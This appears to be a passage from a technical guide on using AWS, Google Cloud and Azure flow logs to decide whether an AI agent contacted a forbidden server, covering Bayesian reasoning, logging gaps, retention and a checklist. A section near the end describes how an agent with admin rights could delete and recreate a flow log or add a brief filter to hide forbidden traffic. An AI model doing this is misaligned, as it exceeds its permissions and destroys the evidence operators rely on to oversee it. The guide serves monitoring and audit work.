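Suppose experience with similar agents suggests a 10% chance that this one made contact. In 1,000 such weeks, the agent would make contact in 100. On the busy Google host from the sampling estimates, a 20-packet connection leaves a record 19% of the time, so 19 of the 100 contacts would appear in the log and 81 would not. The log would have no record of contact in 981 weeks, which include the 900 without contact and the 81 with unrecorded contact. Finding no record therefore lowers the operator's estimate only from 10% to about 8%.

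A log that records 99% of contacts would miss one of the 100 weeks with contact. It would have no record of contact in 901 of the 1,000 weeks, so the chance that contact occurred in a week with no record falls to about 0.1%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results:

```
chance of contact after silence = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p))
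```

Here p is the probability, before the search, that the agent made contact, and d is the probability that the search would find a record of that contact if it happened. The formula assumes that the search never finds a record of contact if the agent made none.

| Chance before the search | After silence, d = 19% | After silence, d = 90% | After silence, d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
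| 10% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% | 1% |

The result depends heavily on how likely contact seemed before anyone checked the log, which is a judgement. If other evidence put that chance at 50%, finding no record in a log that captures about 90% of such contacts still leaves a 9% chance that contact occurred.

The value of d depends on the claim as well as the log. If the customer keeps all log entries, logs from the same busy Google host rarely omit a large transfer. A missing record is therefore good evidence that the machine did not upload several megabytes to the address, but very weak evidence that it never connected briefly.

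Doubts about the five conditions also lower d. An investigator who is 98% sure of each, and treats them as independent, can expect the log to record a real contact only about 90% of the time, even without sampling. If the starting chance of contact was 10%, a missing record lowers it to about 1%, roughly ten times the chance that remains with a log that records 99% of contacts. The investigator can't control sampling on a Google host, but can check most of these conditions.

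### Settings that leave gaps

No provider keeps flow records for a network until the customer turns logging on. Google Cloud, for example, leaves it off by default for new subnets. Turning it on after an incident doesn't recover records of earlier traffic.

An AWS flow log can omit most of the traffic even when it is on. AWS's *FlowLog*, the reference page for a flow log's properties, lists three traffic types to choose from, ACCEPT, REJECT and ALL. An engineer looking for firewall problems might choose REJECT, and the log would then omit every successful connection. If a log set to ACCEPT has no record of traffic to an address, that can support the claim that the agent never got through to it, but not that the agent never tried, because the log omits rejected attempts.

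AWS customers can't change a flow log's settings or format after creating it, so they have to replace the log. Deleting the old log before creating the new one leaves a gap in the records. Customers can avoid this by creating the new one first, since AWS allows up to 250 flow logs per resource. If the current flow log's creationTime is later than the period in question, that log can't cover the period, although an earlier one might have.

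On Google Cloud, a filter can discard records that don't match it. A customer who cares only about internal traffic might filter out every record with an outside address at either end. According to Google Cloud, filters can test whether a field differs from a value, so a filter could remove all records for one address and leave the rest of the log looking normal. Filters can't test byte counts or start and end times, so they can't single out small transfers.

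The investigator may not know that a filter exists. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot data issues in Flow Analyzer*, a help page for its flow log analysis tool, advises users to check whether others in the project have set one.

Logging can also miss a single interface. If a Google Cloud machine has interfaces in several networks, the customer has to turn on logging for each interface's subnet. Azure customers can create flow logs for a network interface, a subnet or a whole virtual network. According to Microsoft's *Create, change, enable, disable, or delete virtual network flow logs*, the interface's log takes precedence over the subnet's, and the subnet's over the network's. The records for the agent's machine may therefore be in a different storage account from the rest of the network's.

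Azure stops writing the flow log when someone changes the storage account's access keys. Many companies change these keys on a schedule, so a routine security measure can accidentally leave a network unlogged until somebody disables and re-enables the flow log. An investigator can check for this by comparing the dates of key changes with gaps in the records.

Microsoft will retire Azure's older NSG flow logs on 30 September 2027 and delete their configurations. Stored records will remain subject to their retention settings, but customers who have not moved to virtual network flow logs by then will get no new records.

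### Searching in the wrong place

A search can also find nothing because the records are in a different log. Google Cloud's *Access flow logs* describes two logs with similar names, and an investigator should search both. One is networkmanagement.googleapis.com/vpc_flows. The other is compute.googleapis.com/vpc_flows, which exists only if the customer turned on subnet logging through the Compute Engine API.

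With Shared VPC, in which several projects use one central network, Google Cloud writes flow records to the project that owns the network, which may not be the project that owns the agent's machine. In that case, someone who searches only the agent's project would find no records.

Searching by machine name can also fail. If a customer turns on subnet logging with the Compute Engine command-line tool, the records have no metadata by default, so they don't contain machine names. Searching by the machine's IP address would still work.

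Tools that check whether logging is on can wrongly report that it is off. Some outside tools check by reading subnet fields, and Google Cloud warns that its Network Management API doesn't set those fields.

On AWS, an account that uses another account's shared VPC or subnet can't look up the flow logs set on it. The operator has to ask the network's owner whether logging was on and how the owner configured it.

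### NODATA, SKIPDATA and no line at all

AWS marks each record with a log-status, which helps to tell a quiet machine from a faulty log:

| What the AWS log has for an interval | Meaning | Does it support "no contact"? |
|---|---|---|
| OK lines, none with the address | Logging worked, and the machine had other traffic | Yes, if no SKIPDATA line covers the same interval |
| A NODATA line | The interface had no traffic | Yes |
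| A SKIPDATA line | AWS skipped some records because of a capacity limit or an internal error | No |
| No line | Logging was off, delivery failed or is late, or someone deleted the records | No |

NODATA and SKIPDATA lines contain an interface and a time span but no addresses or counts. One SKIPDATA line can represent several missing flows, so the investigator can't tell how many are missing or where they went.

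AWS defines NODATA as no network traffic to or from the interface, but it is safer to read it as no traffic of the kinds AWS logs. A machine that only looked up names through Amazon's resolver might well produce NODATA lines, though AWS doesn't say so.

A custom format without the log-status field omits these markers. A minute with no traffic would then probably look the same as a minute with skipped records, so anyone who may need to claim that something didn't happen should include the field.

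To find skipped records, the investigator can count log-status values for each interface, using the sample queries in AWS's *Troubleshoot VPC Flow Logs*. The investigator can also compare the log with the bill, because when AWS skips records, its cost tool reports more records than AWS published. The same comparison might reveal that someone deleted a large part of the stored log, but one missing record would make far too small a difference to notice.

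AWS doesn't publish the capacity limit that triggers SKIPDATA. A burst of thousands of connections presumably makes skipping more likely, so a missing record is weaker evidence that nothing happened during a burst than when the machine has little traffic.

Delivery can also fail after AWS has captured the traffic. AWS describes three errors:

- "Rate limited" can mean that an interface produced more records than AWS can publish in the time available, or that the customer has reached the quota for log groups (containers for records in CloudWatch Logs).
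- "Access error" means that the role AWS uses to deliver the records lacks the necessary permissions or trust settings.
- "Unknown error" means that something failed inside the flow log service.

A flow log can have the status "Active" without any records in its destination, so the investigator should check the separate delivery status, which is SUCCESS or FAILED. The delivery status appears to describe only the present, so a gap in the records would be the only sign of a failure fixed last month.

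Neither Google's nor Azure's record format has a field like log-status. Google's DROPPED value marks packets that the network dropped, not log entries that Google lost. An idle machine on either cloud therefore leaves the same empty log as one whose logging has failed.

Azure's flow states allow a partial check for missing records. A begin tuple should be followed by a continue or end tuple within about five minutes. If neither has arrived well after that, some records are probably missing. The check works only if a connection was open when the gap began.

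On all three clouds, the operator can test logging with a heartbeat. Every minute, another machine opens a short connection to the agent's machine over the interface that the agent uses. If every heartbeat appears in the log, logging was on, covered the interface and delivered its records. Sending the heartbeat from another machine is better because an agent with full control of its own machine could stop a program there. Google samples packets, so on most hosts each heartbeat needs about 1,000 packets to leave a record reliably. Heartbeats can't reveal a filter that drops only records involving some other address.

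### Who can switch off the log or delete records?

Switching off a flow log and deleting its stored records require separate permissions. On Azure, deleting a flow log leaves its records in place. Disabling it keeps its settings so that someone can turn it on again, so a flow log that is on today may have been off last week.

Some less obvious permissions also let someone stop new records. On AWS, someone who can edit the delivery role can cause an access error without touching the flow log itself. On Azure, permission to write to the storage account is enough. Each Azure file covers one interface for one hour, and Microsoft adds data to it every minute. Microsoft warns that if anyone edits, overwrites or deletes the file's content during this process, all later writes to that hour's file can fail. An edit at 14:02 could therefore leave the investigator without records of that machine's traffic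 for the next 58 minutes, so an hourly file that ends early on a busy machine is worth checking.

Switching off a flow log normally leaves a record elsewhere, because CloudTrail, Google's Cloud Audit Logs and Azure's Activity Log record such changes by default. CloudTrail's built-in history and Azure's Activity Log go back only 90 days, so an investigator needs an exported copy to check for earlier changes.

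Changes to stored files are harder to trace because the default audit settings don't cover them. Someone with write permission could download a file from S3 or Azure storage, remove one line and upload the rest. CloudWatch Logs and Google's Cloud Logging are safer in this respect because users can delete whole logs but can't edit single entries.

AWS can deliver signed summaries of CloudTrail files, which let a reader detect later changes to the files. The flow log documentation of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft describes no such signature for flow records. A customer who needs to show that nobody altered the flow records has to use storage that prevents changes and deletions for a set period. All three providers offer this. On Azure, such storage might also block the flow log's own updates, so the operator should test it first.

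Records can also disappear because they reach the end of their retention period:

| Where the records are | How long they stay by default |
|---|---|
| Google's Cloud Logging | 30 days |
| AWS CloudWatch Logs | Until someone sets a retention period or deletes them |
| AWS S3 | Until a person or a clean-up rule deletes them |
| Azure storage | For the number of days the customer enters, or until someone deletes them if that number is 0 |

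Google's default retention period is the most likely to cause a false negative. An operator who learns of a possible contact six weeks later will find no log entries from that time, whatever the agent did.

### An agent that can change the log

An agent may hold some of these permissions itself, since programs on a machine can usually obtain the credentials of the machine's identity. Suppose the identity has administrator rights on AWS. The agent deletes the flow log at 14:00, contacts a forbidden server, and creates an identical flow log at 14:10. The next day, the flow log is active, has the right format and contains records from before and after the gap. The gap, the new creation time and the CloudTrail entries are the only signs of what happened. On Google Cloud, the agent could hide the same traffic by adding a filter for ten minutes, and only the audit log would show it.

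An agent with nothing to hide might reasonably propose switching off flow logs if a user asks it to reduce cloud costs, because the logs can be expensive.

Deletion also affects the Bayes calculation, because an agent that made contact has more reason to delete records than one that didn't. Suppose the evidence is deleted after one contact in ten. A log that captures 99% of contacts would then show only about 89% of them. If the chance of contact was 10% before checking the log, finding no record would lower it to 1.2%, instead of 0.1% without deletion.

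The usual way to protect the records is to store them in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach. AWS can deliver flow logs to other accounts, including to an S3 bucket that someone else owns. Google customers can export records elsewhere or use Shared VPC. Microsoft allows storage in another subscription, but only within the same Entra tenant (the customer's directory of users and permissions), so an identity with rights over the whole tenant could still reach the records.

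A separate account protects records that have already arrived. The flow log's settings usually stay in the account where the agent works, so an agent with the right permissions could stop new records. The best fix is to withhold those permissions. On AWS, a company can also set an organisation-wide rule that stops even an account's administrators from deleting flow logs. Sending the audit log to the separate account preserves the evidence if someone changes the settings. The operator could then avoid mistaking the gap for a quiet period, even without knowing what the agent did during it.

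### What to check before claiming "no contact"

1. **Interfaces.** List every interface that the agent and its tools used in the period, including those of hosted tools, and confirm that a flow log covered each one.
2. **Continuity.** Check the flow log's creation time, and search the audit log for anyone who created, deleted, disabled or changed it. On Azure, include changes to storage keys.
3. **Settings at the time.** On AWS, the traffic type should be ALL. On Google Cloud, there should be no filter, and the secondary sampling rate should be 100%. Today's settings may differ from those in force during the period.
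4. **Excluded traffic.** If the contact could have been a name lookup or another kind of traffic that the provider leaves out, search the log that does cover it.
5. **Faults.** Look for SKIPDATA lines, delivery errors, missing heartbeats and Azure files that end early.
6. **Late records.** Repeat the search after the longest delivery delay that the operator has seen.
7. **Custody.** Confirm that the period is within the retention time, and find out who could have deleted or edited the records. If the agent could, rely on a copy that was out of its reach.
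8. **The search itself.** Search for a connection that certainly took place, using the same method. If it doesn't turn up, the method or the log is at fault.
9. **The chance of a record.** Estimate how likely the smallest contact of concern was to leave a record, especially on Google Cloud.
10. **The wording.** Keep the claim as narrow as the evidence, for example: "The complete AWS flow log for this interface has no traffic with 198.51.100.7 between 1 and 7 September."
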